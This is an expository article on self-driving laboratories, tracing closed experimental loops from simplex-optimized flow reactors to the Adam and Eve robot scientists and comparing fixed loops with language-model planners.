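# Self-driving laboratories without a general planner

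## What a closed experimental loop is, and what a general planner adds

A self-driving laboratory consists of automated equipment and a program that selects experiments, runs them, analyses the results and uses them to select the next experiments, within a domain that people defined beforehand. Chemists use such laboratories to raise the yield of reactions, materials scientists to look for better catalysts and thin films, and biologists to screen drugs and engineer proteins. Programs have adjusted chemical reactors in response to measurements since the 1970s, before the term "self-driving laboratory" was in use. The earliest of these programs used no knowledge of chemistry and only changed a few settings to raise a measured number. More recently, some laboratories have handed the planning to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which can take a request in ordinary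 words and work out which experiments might answer it. The older and newer laboratories differ mainly in which decisions people make and which the program makes.

### The parts of a loop

Every self-driving laboratory runs a closed loop, a cycle in which measured results determine the next experiment without a person choosing it. *The rise of self-driving labs in chemical and materials sciences* (Abolhasani and Kumacheva, 2023) describes the cycle in four steps: the equipment carries out an experiment the program selected, instruments collect the data, the program updates its model, and the program selects the next set of conditions. Before the loop starts, an operator defines the objective of the campaign (one complete run of the loop on one problem) and can also supply a starting hypothesis about the reaction, or the permitted ranges of temperature, pressure and concentration.

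Suppose a chemist wants more product from a reaction in a heated tube. She lets the program vary the temperature from 40 to 100 °C in steps of 10, and the reaction time from 5 to 30 minutes in steps of 5. The seven temperatures and six reaction times give 42 possible experiments. These are the design space, the set of experiments the program may propose. The action space is everything the program can make the equipment, software or network do. It may be wider than the design space if, for example, the heater can reach 150 °C and the control computer has an internet connection.

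The objective is the quantity the program tries to raise or lower. Here it is the yield, the percentage of the starting material that ends up as product. An instrument at the end of the tube measures the yield by converting the strength of a light signal into a percentage. The program also needs a decision rule, which uses past results to choose the next experiment. The chemist picks a crude one. The program changes one setting by one step and keeps going in the same direction while the yield rises. When the yield falls, the program goes back to the best point so far and tries a direction not yet tested there. Her stopping rule ends the campaign once every neighbour of the best point has given a lower yield, or after 20 experiments.

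The first run, at 60 °C and 10 minutes, yields 41%. The second, at 70 °C and 10 minutes, yields 52%. In the next cycle, the program compares the two yields, finds a rise and follows its rule to raise the temperature another step. It checks that 80 °C is within the permitted range, sends the setting to the heater, waits for the mixture to pass through the tube and reads a yield of 49% from the instrument. Because the yield fell, the program returns to 70 °C and varies the time instead. Runs of 15, 20 and 25 minutes yield 58%, 61% and 60%. The program then tests the two remaining neighbours of the best point, 60 °C and 80 °C at 20 minutes, which yield 57% and 55%. It stops after eight experiments, with 70 °C and 20 minutes as the best settings it found.

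The answer may be wrong. The rule tests only neighbouring conditions, so it would have missed a higher yield at 100 °C and 5 minutes. The one-point gap between 20 and 25 minutes may be measurement error. And if a different solvent would have doubled the yield, running more cycles could not have revealed it, because the solvent was never a variable.

Noise, the second of these problems, is easy to underrate. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, ran an optimizer on a simulated six-variable problem and found that it did worse as they added more random error to the results. In their view, running more experiments often cannot make up for imprecise ones. They also recommend comparing any decision rule with a random choice of experiments. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, cite simulation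 studies in which random sampling beat methods that chose experiments based on a theory. A rule based on a mistaken model of the problem can direct the search to the wrong places.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, describe the loop in general notation. At step t, the program has a history hₜ of past experiments and results. It picks an action aₜ from a feasible set A(hₜ), at a cost c(aₜ) in time and material, and the laboratory returns an observation oₜ. After two runs of the example, hₜ contains the two settings and their yields of 41% and 52%. The feasible set depends on the history because the options can change during a campaign, such as when a reagent runs out or a mixture turns out to clog the tube. Chen and colleagues also distinguish problems in which each experiment stands alone from those in which an experiment is a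 chain of steps, such as mixing, heating and ageing, with effects that show only at the end. The latter may require a program to plan several steps ahead, though only in a narrow sense, since people have already specified which steps exist.

### Automation and screening without a loop

Much laboratory automation involves no loop. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the usual arrangement, in which a scientist sets up a sequence of processes, the machine executes it, and the scientist analyses the results. In the example, the machine would repeat the reaction all night at 70 °C for 20 minutes. It may do so more accurately than any person, but the tenth result does not affect the eleventh run.

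High-throughput screening runs many different experiments but has no closed loop, because it works through a list prepared beforehand. Drug companies test libraries of hundreds of thousands or millions of compounds this way. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, call this slow and wasteful, since the machine tests every compound and makes no use of what it has already found. Their own robot, Eve, could screen this way or switch to choosing compounds from earlier results, so whether a machine runs a closed loop depends more on how it is being used at the time than on its hardware.

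Screening can be the better choice when there are few possible experiments. With only 42, the chemist could run them all and find the peak at 100 °C that her loop missed. A loop is more useful when there are too many experiments to run. Chen and colleagues give the example of a procedure with four options at each injection of a reagent, where n injections allow 4ⁿ different sequences. At 32 injections, there are about 18 quintillion.

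Fox and Martens (2026) point out in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* that people often confuse automation with autonomy. Their clearest example is the cloud laboratory, where researchers submit experiments as code over the internet and robots carry them out. The equipment may be very advanced, but the researchers still choose every experiment. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, describe the careful selection of experiments as one of the main differences between self-driving laboratories and high-throughput or cloud facilities.

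In the opposite case, an algorithm chooses the experiment and a person does the manual work. Volk and Abolhasani call this a piecewise system. A researcher types the results into the program, reads off the next conditions and sets up the experiment by hand. They reserve the term "closed-loop" for systems that need no human help in the cycle. Removing the human affects speed and how much data a laboratory can produce, but the program chooses the experiment in both cases.

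### What a general planner may decide

The chemist's loop is fixed, meaning that people set its variables, permitted actions and objective or rules before the run, and the program cannot change them. Published systems fit this description well. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes a platform that mixes solutions, photographs them and selects new mixtures to map when droplets separate out. The only task left to people is to define the initial search space, but in doing so they decide which ingredients count, and other people had already decided that the platform should collect images of droplets. Musslick and colleagues conclude that the best-known closed loops in biology, materials science and psychology also work within spaces of experiments and models that researchers defined.

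According to Fox and Martens, autonomous platforms that do well at one objective seldom carry over to another without re-engineering. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the first generation of self-driving laboratories. They hope later ones can move between kinds of reaction and material with little reconfiguration. Language models are part of that hope because they can translate a request in ordinary language into experimental actions.

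A general planner is a system, today a language model, that takes a goal stated in words and chooses the variables, methods and steps itself. If the chemist typed "find a way to get more of this product", a general planner might read up on the reaction and conclude that the solvent matters more than the temperature. It might also write new code for the pumps, or decide that yield after purification is a better measure than yield at the end of the tube. The table compares these decisions.

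| Decision | Fixed loop | General planner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | People | People, in words |
| Variables and their ranges | People, before the run | Planner may choose and revise them |
| Method | People, before the run | Planner may choose it |
| Measure of success | People, before the run | Planner may choose one to fit the goal |
| Tools | People, before the run | Planner may pick among those it can reach, or write software |
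| Next experiment | Program, by its decision rule | Planner, or an optimizer that it sets up |
| When to stop | Program, by a rule people wrote | Planner may judge |

The right-hand column uses the word "may" because a language model in a laboratory is not automatically a general planner. If the chemist gave a model the yields so far and asked it to name the next of her 42 experiments, the model would serve as a decision rule, and the loop would be as fixed as before. The model could also be a convenient way to type instructions to an ordinary optimizer. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that even most systems with more freedom still depend on human-defined objectives, established tools and restricted environments.

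It is also unclear how useful the extra freedom is. Musslick and colleagues suggest that language models could widen the set of possible experiments by identifying new variables, which earlier automation could not do. They note the objection that a model trained on existing literature may mostly rediscover known hypotheses and experiments, and whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

### King's four classes

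Ross King, who helped build Eve and its predecessor, the yeast-genetics robot Adam, sorts scientific AI into four classes. An AI scientific assistant supports particular activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out multi-step computational research, which need not involve physical experiments. A self-driving laboratory selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. An AI Scientist, the most ambitious of the four, also generates hypotheses and revises them based on its experiments, with some stated degree of autonomy.

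King says that the classes overlap, and his examples show this. He lists Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected language models to web search, code and laboratory hardware, among the agentic systems, though it ran physical experiments. He classes Adam as an AI Scientist because it tested explicit hypotheses, yet he describes its domain as narrow and highly structured, and in that respect Adam resembles a self-driving laboratory. He credits his own machine, Eve, with establishing the architecture of the self-driving laboratory, which is generous because closed loops for optimizing reactions are decades older.

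Other authors divide autonomy differently, usually into numbered levels. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* places Adam and Eve at level 4 of five and a mobile robot chemist at level 3, the minimum for a self-driving laboratory. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* places the mobile robotic chemist at level 4 of five. King puts a closed loop with a goal set by people at level 3, while Fox and Martens put it at level 4. Saying that a laboratory has "reached level 4" without naming the scale therefore conveys very little. The table is more informative because its rows show which decisions people kept for each machine.

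A higher level of autonomy does not mean better science. King insists on reporting autonomy separately from capability and reliability, because a system working within a predefined question may make an important discovery, while a fully autonomous one may produce trivial or incorrect work.

### Bounded agency

King uses the textbook definition of an intelligent agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts to maximize its chance of achieving its goals. By that standard, even the chemist's crude program is a modest agent, because it had a goal and chose actions based on what it measured. But it worked within limits it had not set and could not change, and goal-directed choice under such limits is bounded agency. Volk and Abolhasani place "self-motivated" laboratories, which would define and pursue their own scientific objectives, at the far end of the scale. They knew of none in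 2024.

The hardest part of the definition to meet is the condition that the system cannot move its limits. If the chemist's program searches a list of temperatures that ends at 100 °C, and can send the heater only temperatures from that list, no result can lead it to request 110 °C. An instruction telling a language model to "stay below 100 °C" has the same purpose, but it is a bound in the same sense only if something besides the model checks the command before it reaches the heater. This is why Chen and colleagues want separate tools to verify what a model proposes.

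What limited the self-driving laboratories that ran without a general planner? It could have been the short list of experiments they could propose, the equipment they could use, the single number they optimized, or simply weak decision rules. And how did these limits and the quality of the experiments change when language models began to plan?

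## Search from results alone: simplex methods and self-optimizing reactors

The crude rule in the heated-tube example changed only one variable at a time, either temperature or time. The sequential simplex, published by Spendley, Hext and Himsworth in 1962, is a better rule and requires no more knowledge of chemistry. It compares a few results, discards the worst and tries conditions on the opposite side of the others. Nelder and Mead made the method more flexible in 1965. It is unrelated to the simplex algorithm of linear programming, and in *labsimplex package*, Paredes and Ágreda (2020) try to keep users of their software from confusing the two.

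### How the simplex moves

A simplex is a figure with one more corner than there are variables. *Simplex Optimization*, a chapter of a LibreTexts online textbook, gives the examples of a triangle for two variables and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner, or vertex, stands for one experiment. The chemist with the heated tube varies temperature and time, so her program starts with three runs. Suppose the program may now choose any value within her ranges, not just the steps of 10 °C and 5 minutes.

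| Run | Temperature (°C) | Time (min) | Yield | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 41% | Start |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 52% | Start |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 50% | Start |
| 4 | 70 | 15 | 58% | Reflect run 1 |
| 5 | 75 | 17.5 | 59% | Expand; replaces run 1 |
| 6 | 85 | 12.5 | 47% | Reflect run 3; rejected |
| 7 | 66.3 | 14.4 | 56% | Contract; replaces run 3 |
| 8 | 71.3 | 21.9 | 61% | Reflect run 2 |

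The program first ranks the three starting runs, and run 1 is the worst. The midpoint between the other two is 65 °C and 12.5 minutes. Run 1 lies 5 °C and 2.5 minutes below that point, so its reflection lies the same distance above it, at 70 °C and 15 minutes. The reflection gives 58%, better than any vertex so far, so the program expands the move to twice as far past the midpoint. The result, run 5, is slightly better still and replaces run 1 in the triangle.

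Run 3 now has the lowest yield. Its reflection, at 85 °C and 12.5 minutes, yields 47%, which is even lower than run 3. The program therefore contracts the simplex by testing a point halfway between run 3 and the midpoint of the other two vertices. This point yields 56%. Run 2 is now the worst, and its reflection yields 61%.

If run 7 had also come out below 50%, the program would have shrunk the whole triangle by keeping the best vertex, run 5, and moving the other two halfway towards it. This would have required two new experiments. The search ends when the triangle is smaller than a size the chemist chose.

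The same arithmetic works for any number of variables. If w is the worst vertex and c is the average of all the others, reflection goes to c + (c − w) and expansion goes to c + 2(c − w). Contraction goes to c − ½(c − w), or to c + ½(c − w) if the reflected point beat the worst vertex but none of the others. Spendley and his co-authors used only reflection and kept the simplex at a constant size. Manson (2021) lists the fuller set of moves that chemists now use, known as the Nelder–Mead method, in *Algorithms for Self-Optimising Chemical Platforms*.

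This rule uses only the order of the yields, so the program would make the same moves if a faulty detector halved every reading. It also doesn't use what the two dials control, so the same order of results would produce the same moves in a different process, such as baking.

### From the factory to the laboratory bench

Spendley, Hext and Himsworth intended their simplex method for factories. In the 1950s the statistician George Box had proposed evolutionary operation, in which plant staff make small, planned changes to a running process and shift it towards whatever works better. Box left the choice of the next changes largely to the plant manager and a committee. The simplex method replaced their judgement with a rule that a machine could follow. Lowe (1974), in *Evolutionary Operation in Action*, knew of no other modification of Box's method that had been used much. By then engineers were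 also connecting computers directly to reactors. Bennett (1971), in *On-Line Economic Optimization of a Chemical Reactor*, designed a control system to find the most economic operating conditions and installed it on a pilot-scale reactor.

Analytical chemists took up computer optimization early, perhaps because their instruments already produced numbers and needed little handling between runs. A gas chromatograph separates a mixture by how quickly its components travel through a heated column. Cram and Leitner used a computer to control the instrument's sampling valve, temperature and gas flow, and judged the conditions by how symmetrical and well separated the peaks were. Deming and Parker reviewed simplex methods in analytical chemistry in 1978. A University of Houston thesis, *Computer-assisted optimization in analytical chemistry*, used the simplex to improve a gas-chromatographic separation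 within a time limit, and to make a colour test for calcium more sensitive while keeping the test's other properties within bounds.

Synthesis was harder to automate, since a machine had to measure out reagents, heat them and take samples before it had a result to use. Winicov and colleagues reported a computer-controlled synthesis system in 1978, and Jonathan Lindsey later built automated chemistry workstations. The Purdue Automatic Synthesis System dates from the same period. Its grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan for eight temperature-controlled reactors, two robot arms and automatic chromatography. The chemist would use a menu to describe the equipment and goals, then pick a search method, with choices ranging from preplanned grids of experiments to the simplex.

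### Why continuous flow suits a loop

A chemist working with flasks can run many planned experiments side by side, so there is less to gain from waiting for one result before starting the next. In a flow reactor, such as the heated tube, the program changes the experiment by changing a pump rate or a temperature, and nobody has to empty or refill a vessel. Holmes (2017) adds in a doctoral thesis that instruments are easy to connect at the outlet. But flow reactors need specialized equipment that is difficult to duplicate, which McMullen (2010), in *Automated Microreactor System for Reaction Development and Online Optimization of Chemical Processes*, gives as a reason to choose each experiment carefully.

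The silicon reactor that McMullen built in Klavs Jensen's group at MIT held 87 microlitres, less than two drops of water. For each experiment, the program set the temperature and the pumps, flushed about 600 microlitres of reagent through the system to clear the previous mixture, and injected a sample into a liquid chromatograph. It then calculated the yield and the next settings. One cycle could take as little as ten minutes. McMullen used a heating element that could also cool, because in a search a cooler run may come straight after a hot one, and a water bath would have taken too long to change temperature.

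The analysis was often the slowest step. At Nottingham, Martyn Poliakoff's group used gas chromatography to optimize the methylation of pentanol, a simple alcohol. Each data point took 35 minutes, and a search over four variables took more than two days. *Real-Time Feedback Control Using Online Attenuated Total Reflection Fourier Transform Infrared* (Skilton, Parrott and colleagues, 2013) describes a switch to infrared measurements of the product stream, which took 3.2 minutes per point and allowed a search to finish in 150 minutes. This comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the second search had only three variables. The researchers also couldn't get yields from the infrared readings until they had run 27 sets of conditions, measured each in duplicate by both methods, and worked out how the spectrum related to the yield.

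### What the reactors optimized

Holmes credits *Intelligent routes to the controlled synthesis of nanoparticles* (Krishnadasan, Brown and colleagues, 2007) with the first self-optimizing reactor of this kind. The reactor made cadmium selenide particles, which glow when light excites them. The program adjusted the temperature and the rates at which two solutions entered the reactor to find the settings that gave the brightest emission at a chosen wavelength. A spectrometer recorded a spectrum from each batch, and the program reduced it to a single "dissatisfaction coefficient", a measure of how far the particles were from the target. The search algorithm, SNOBFIT, refines the best result while also exploring other settings.

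The MIT work began with McMullen and Jensen's *An Intelligent Microreactor System for Real-Time Optimization of a Chemical Reaction*. McMullen then optimized three reactions: a condensation, which joins two molecules and releases water; a Heck reaction, which uses palladium to attach a carbon ring to another molecule; and the oxidation of benzyl alcohol to benzaldehyde. At Nottingham, Parrott, Bourne and colleagues (2011), in *Self-optimizing continuous reactions in supercritical carbon dioxide*, combined a flow reactor, online analysis and a control algorithm that needed no human intervention. Their solvent was carbon dioxide under enough heat and pressure that small changes in either alter its properties. According to Holmes, the four variables in the methylation of pentanol were temperature, pressure, carbon dioxide flow and the proportion of methylating agent. The algorithm was the super-modified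 simplex, which needed fewer moves than the standard simplex to reach an optimum. Two days at 35 minutes a point would allow about 80 measurements. The table lists the campaigns with fuller records.

| Campaign | Variables | Objective | Algorithm | Experiments | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnadasan and colleagues, nanoparticles | Two injection rates, temperature | Brightness at a chosen wavelength | SNOBFIT | Limit of 100 | Settings for the chosen colour |
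| McMullen, condensation | Temperature, time | Yield and production rate combined | Steepest descent; simplex; SNOBFIT | 13; 30; 36 | About 100 °C and 30 seconds in all three |
| McMullen, Heck reaction | Time, amount of one reactant | Yield | Simplex | 19 | 83% |
| McMullen, oxidation | Temperature, time, concentration, amount of oxidant | Yield | Simplex | 46 | 80% |
| Skilton and colleagues, methylation | Temperature, two flow rates | Yield | Super-modified simplex | About 47, from the timings | Over 99% |

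The condensation wasn't a fair comparison of the three algorithms, although steepest descent appeared to do best. This method runs a small grid of experiments, estimates which way the result improves fastest and moves in that direction. It had an easy surface to search, which sloped steadily towards one corner of the permitted region. SNOBFIT's 36 experiments don't show how soon it found the answer, because McMullen had set it in advance to run six rounds of six. The program could choose temperatures from 40 to 100 °C and times from 30 to 300 seconds, and all three searches ended at or next to the hottest, shortest run allowed. The ranges McMullen entered therefore determined the answer at least as much as the choice of algorithm did, and there may have been better conditions just above 100 °C.

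People had done much of the work on the Heck reaction before the loop started. McMullen and his collaborators tried different solvents, palladium sources and ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and tune its behaviour) until they found a mixture that did not clog the channels. They also fixed the temperature at 90 °C. This left the simplex two variables to adjust, the reaction time and the ratio of the two reactants. It began with a 41% yield at 3 minutes and equal amounts of the reactants, and in 19 runs it reached 83% near 6 minutes with five times as much of one reactant as of the other. The campaign used about 6 grams of the scarcer reactant. Doubling the yield was useful, but the simplex only adjusted the settings of a recipe that already worked.

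The oxidation better demonstrates what the method can do without chemical knowledge. Benzaldehyde is an intermediate, and if it stays too long with the oxidant, chromium trioxide, it turns into benzoic acid. The program had no information about this and only adjusted four settings to raise one number. After 46 runs, roughly a working day, it settled on 88 °C, 48 seconds and 0.65 molecules of oxidant for each molecule of alcohol. A chemist might have predicted the last figure. Each chromium atom can take up three electrons and each alcohol molecule gives up two in becoming benzaldehyde, so two-thirds of a molecule of oxidant is just enough. The program started at 1.0 and came close to this ratio without using the reaction equation, though the close match may be partly luck, since the best amount of oxidant depended on the other three settings.

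### Getting stuck

The chemist in Section 1 missed a higher yield at 100 °C and 5 minutes, and the triangle that climbed towards 70 °C and 20 minutes would have missed it too. In the LibreTexts chapter, the simplex continues until it reaches the global optimum or can improve no further, but the search results alone don't show which has happened. The simplest remedy is to start again from a different place and see whether the program returns to the same peak. If it does, a missed peak is less likely, though each restart requires another campaign.

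SNOBFIT builds this caution into a single campaign. It begins with experiments spread across the whole design space, then fits a quadratic, a simple curved surface, to the results around the best point and around other promising points, and proposes the settings where each surface predicts the best outcome. The user also reserves a fraction of the experiments, 30% in the nanoparticle work, for regions the program has not yet visited. These local surfaces are a simpler forerunner of the surrogate models used in Bayesian optimization, which cover the whole design space and attach an uncertainty to every prediction.

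Skilton and colleagues also ran SNOBFIT on the methylation. Each measurement took 8 minutes instead of 3.2, because the settings were farther apart and the reactor needed longer to reach them. Like the simplex, SNOBFIT found a yield above 99%, but at 246 °C instead of 200 °C. To check the two results, they measured 252 points on a regular grid in about 24 hours and found that both were right. The best yields filled a broad region in which the methylating agent was in excess, and each algorithm had stopped in a different part of it. Few chemists can check a search this thoroughly. With gas chromatography, the grid would have taken at least ten times as long and used more than 50 litres of chemicals.

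The edge of the design space can also trap a simplex. In McMullen's condensation, the triangle reached the 30-second limit and collapsed onto it, and the program then varied only the temperature. This did no harm because the best point was on that edge. For the Heck reaction, McMullen added a penalty. When the next point exceeded the limit on the second reactant, the program ran the experiment at the limit, measured a yield of around 80% and entered it as 0%. This false result moved the triangle back inside the design space. Once the triangle had contracted, the program removed the penalty in case the real optimum was on the boundary.

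### Noise and drift

McMullen argues that the simplex copes well with measurement error because it acts on the worst point rather than the best. A small error changes a move only if it changes the ranking. But near a peak, the yields at the vertices differ by less than the error, so the ranking becomes arbitrary. By the end of the Heck campaign, several conditions gave yields that McMullen could not tell apart. A single reading that is too high by chance causes more trouble, because that vertex stays in the triangle and the program never measures it again. The usual protection is to repeat the measurement at any vertex that has survived several moves.

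Repeats also help to catch drift, when the same settings start to give different results. In the Heck reaction, palladium built up on the channel walls at higher temperatures and the yield fell. A simplex search comparing a later run with an earlier one would have treated the difference as an effect of the settings, because settings and yields are its only data. At 90 °C the deposits formed much more slowly and the yield stayed stable, so the chemists fixed the temperature and let the program adjust only the other settings.

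### Choices with no order, and more than one goal

Reflection and contraction depend on averages, so they work for temperature but not for the choice of solvent, because no solvent is halfway between toluene and pyridine. A chemist could run a separate simplex for each solvent, but this soon requires many experiments. Choosing a solvent first and then optimizing the other variables takes fewer experiments but is risky. *Simultaneous Screening and Reaction Optimization in an Automated Segmented-Flow Microreactor System* warns that chemists can easily overlook the best catalyst if it is active only under particular conditions.

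Reizman and Jensen worked around this for an alkylation reaction with ten possible solvents, which people had listed in advance. As Holmes describes it, their program ran a few experiments in each solvent, varying time, temperature and concentration, and fitted a separate model to each. It then focused on the regions where the models predicted good results and ran more experiments to reduce the uncertainty about the leading solvents. It made a steepest-descent search over the three continuous variables only after it had narrowed the choice to one solvent.

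Pursuing several goals at once is difficult in a different way, because a simplex can rank its vertices only by a single number. In the methylation, the settings with the highest yield did not produce the least waste. Skilton and colleagues calculated the kilograms of waste per kilogram of product across their grid and found the lowest value, 0.91, at 270 °C, where the yield was just 71%. Jumbam, Skilton and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Self-Optimisation Targets on the Methylation of Alcohols*, had already optimized the same kind of reactor for four targets: yield, output for a given reactor size and time, waste, and the first two multiplied together. The last target combines two goals into one number that the program can use. McMullen's objective for the condensation was similar, and was meant to favour short runs without sacrificing yield. But how much yield is worth giving up for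 less waste depends on the price of the materials, the cost of disposal and what the product is for. The loop optimizes for whatever weights it is given, even badly chosen ones, and McMullen accepts that the weights depend heavily on the application.

### What a model of the reaction would add

Each of these campaigns has one objective, and changing it usually means running a new search. McMullen and Jensen also tried a loop that used some knowledge of chemistry. For a reaction between isoprene and maleic anhydride, they wrote down four possible rate laws, equations for how the speed of a reaction depends on the concentrations. The program chose the experiments that would best distinguish the four. Holmes reports that five experiments singled out one rate law and a sixth confirmed it. After further experiments to determine its constants, the researchers used the equation to predict how the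 reaction would behave in a reactor 500 times larger. They could also have used it to look for the highest yield or the fastest production without running a new search.

This works if the right equation is on the list. Holmes points out that a reaction with many participants, such as a metal-catalysed coupling, could have hundreds of candidate equations and might form by-products that none of them includes. A simplex search doesn't need an equation. If an unexpected side reaction lowers the yield, the search moves away from those conditions.

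Self-optimization can even help chemists find new products. In *Automated Serendipity with Self-Optimizing Continuous-Flow Reactors*, Amara, Streng and colleagues passed aniline, dimethyl carbonate and tetrahydrofuran over a catalyst and used self-optimization to target both known and unknown products. Some of the results were unusual compounds in which the tetrahydrofuran had itself reacted. Such a program can raise the output of a substance nobody has identified, because it needs only a signal to increase. The chemists identified the substances and proposed how they had formed.

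## Hypotheses in a fixed vocabulary: Adam and Eve

Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales wanted a loop that would produce a statement about biology, rather than the list of settings and the yield that a self-optimizing reactor produces. They chose baker's yeast, a single-celled organism with about 6,000 genes. Biologists had studied yeast for more than 150 years, but around 30% of its genes still had no known function (King, Young and colleagues, 2005, *The Robot Scientist Project*). Many genes encode an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular chemical reaction in the cell. The group's first machines had to work out which gene encodes which enzyme.

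### A cell written as logic

The program's information about yeast came from a model of yeast metabolism, the network of reactions that turns nutrients into the substances a cell needs. King and colleagues wrote the model in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. It represented each chemical as a point and each enzyme as an arrow from one chemical to another. In the first study, the model predicted that a cell would grow if the arrows led from its nutrients to the amino acids tryptophan, phenylalanine and tyrosine.

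To find out which reaction on the map a gene's enzyme catalyzes, the machine tests a strain of yeast that lacks the gene. If the strain cannot grow on a basic mixture of nutrients, adding the right chemical may restore growth. If anthranilate works, for example, the missing enzyme probably acts before anthranilate on the map.

The program used both deduction and abduction. Deduction derives a prediction from a hypothesis. For example, if a cell must make tryptophan to grow, and a cell without gene X cannot make it, then a cell without gene X will not grow. Abduction starts with a result and infers a possible explanation. If the cell did not grow, perhaps it could not make tryptophan. The program had to test this explanation, which may be false even if its premises are true, because the cell may have failed to grow for some other reason.

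Sparkes and colleagues give an example in the program's notation: encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'). The first code stands for a gene and the second for a class of enzyme, so the statement means that gene YBR166C encodes shikimate dehydrogenase. This is false, since the gene encodes another enzyme in the same part of the map. The program derives a second kind of hypothesis from a statement like this, that a certain chemical will affect the growth of the strain without that gene. All of Adam's hypotheses took one of these two forms.

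### Choosing an experiment by price and probability

Several hypotheses often fit the results so far, and the program has to decide which experiment to run next. Suppose a strain without gene G fails to grow, and three hypotheses remain. The table gives each hypothesis's probability and the growth it predicts in two possible experiments. The probabilities are invented, but Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists these relative prices for the chemicals.

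| Gene G encodes the enzyme that... | Probability | Add anthranilate (price 10) | Add phenylpyruvate (price 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes anthranilate | 10% | Growth | No growth |
| converts anthranilate on the way to tryptophan | 10% | No growth | No growth |
| makes phenylpyruvate, which becomes phenylalanine | 80% | No growth | Growth |

Anthranilate is cheaper, but there is a 90% chance that the strain won't grow on it. Two hypotheses would then remain, and phenylpyruvate would be needed as well, so the expected cost of starting with anthranilate is 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. Starting with phenylpyruvate has an 80% chance of settling the question in one experiment. If the strain doesn't grow on it, the third hypothesis is ruled out, the other two rise to 50% each, and testing anthranilate distinguishes between them. The expected cost of this order is 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 32, and it takes 1.2 experiments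 on average instead of 1.9.

With more hypotheses and more chemicals, there are too many possible sequences of experiments for a computer to compare them all. King and colleagues used an approximation that scores each candidate experiment t and picks the lowest score:

score(t) = C(t) + C̄ × [p(t) × J(growth) + (1 − p(t)) × J(no growth)]

C(t) is the price of the experiment, and C̄ is the average price of the others still available. p(t) is the probability of growth, found by adding the probabilities of all the hypotheses that predict it. J estimates how many more experiments the program would need after each outcome. It equals −Σ p(h)⌊log₂ p(h)⌋, where p(h) is the probability of each remaining hypothesis and the half-brackets mean rounding down. J is 0 when one hypothesis is left and 1 when two equally likely ones are left. In the example, phenylpyruvate scores 32 and anthranilate scores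 46. The score for anthranilate is too high, since its true expected cost is 37, but the program still makes the right choice.

The method assumes that a hypothesis can have a probability. King acknowledges in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that this assumption is controversial and that the philosopher Karl Popper, among others, rejected it. He replies that most working scientists make the same assumption without stating it.

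### The 2004 trial

The group first tested the method on a problem with known answers. The machine was a forerunner of Adam, with a liquid-handling robot, an instrument that measured yeast growth and computers that did the reasoning. A technician had to carry the plates of yeast to and from the incubators. The task was to rediscover the functions of eight genes involved in making the three amino acids. The machine could add nine chemicals singly or in pairs, which gave 45 mixtures for each gene and 360 possible experiments. Each round covered four genes and took two days. Running every experiment would have taken about six months at that rate, but the researchers allowed only five rounds.

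*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) compares the scoring method with choosing experiments at random and with always choosing the cheapest one. It reports that the scoring method cut costs threefold compared with cheapest-first and a hundredfold compared with random choice, and that it performed competitively with people given the same task.

The hundredfold saving is less impressive than it sounds because one of the nine chemicals, phosphoenolpyruvate, cost more than 900 times as much as anthranilate and was in a fifth of the 45 mixtures. A random strategy would keep using it, while any strategy that took prices into account would avoid it unless there was no alternative. Cheapest-first is a more demanding comparison, and the evidence there is mixed. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Combining inductive logic programming, active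 learning and robotics* (Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, 2001), cheapest-first spent less on chemicals than the scoring method but took 10 days to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 6 for random choice and 4 for the scoring method. The evidence that the scoring method is faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is cheaper.

The stock of chemicals also limited what the machine could learn. For five of the eight genes, even a better decision rule could only have narrowed the answer to a group of two to four enzymes, because the chemicals needed to tell them apart were not available. The measurements were also unreliable. King and colleagues estimated the error in judging growth at around 25%, caused mostly by the robot working in a non-sterile room and yeast spreading between plates.

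### Adam's twenty hypotheses

Adam, which the group commissioned at the end of 2005, had its own freezer of yeast strains, three incubators and three robot arms, and could start about 1,000 growth experiments a day. It repeated the 2004 task with the manual steps automated and did slightly better than its forerunner. The group then gave Adam a problem whose answer they did not know. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes but did not know which genes encoded them. King's group called these "locally orphan" enzymes.

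The map now had to cover more than 1,000 reactions instead of about ten, and abduction by pure logic was too slow. The *Supporting Online Material* to the 2009 paper describes the replacement method, which relies on similarities between genes in different species. The enzyme 2-aminoadipate transaminase, for example, helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Adam searched a database for a known gene for this enzyme in any organism and found one in the brown rat. It then compared the rat protein with the proteins that yeast genes encode and found three close matches. Similar proteins often descend from a common ancestor and keep its function, so Adam formed three hypotheses, each proposing that one of the three yeast genes encodes the enzyme.

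To test them, Adam looked for chemicals within two reactions of the enzyme on the map and found three that it had in stock. The supplement does not mention weighing prices against probabilities at this stage, although King's later account describes this as part of Adam's design. The rediscovery task is therefore the clearest demonstration of choosing experiments by cost, while the study that produced the new findings used a simpler method.

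The measurements were harder than in 2004 because biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. Removing one of the remaining genes might slow yeast growth only slightly. Adam grew the altered strain and normal yeast with and without each chemical, using 24 repeats of each combination. It then used statistical learning methods to test whether the chemical affected the two strains differently.

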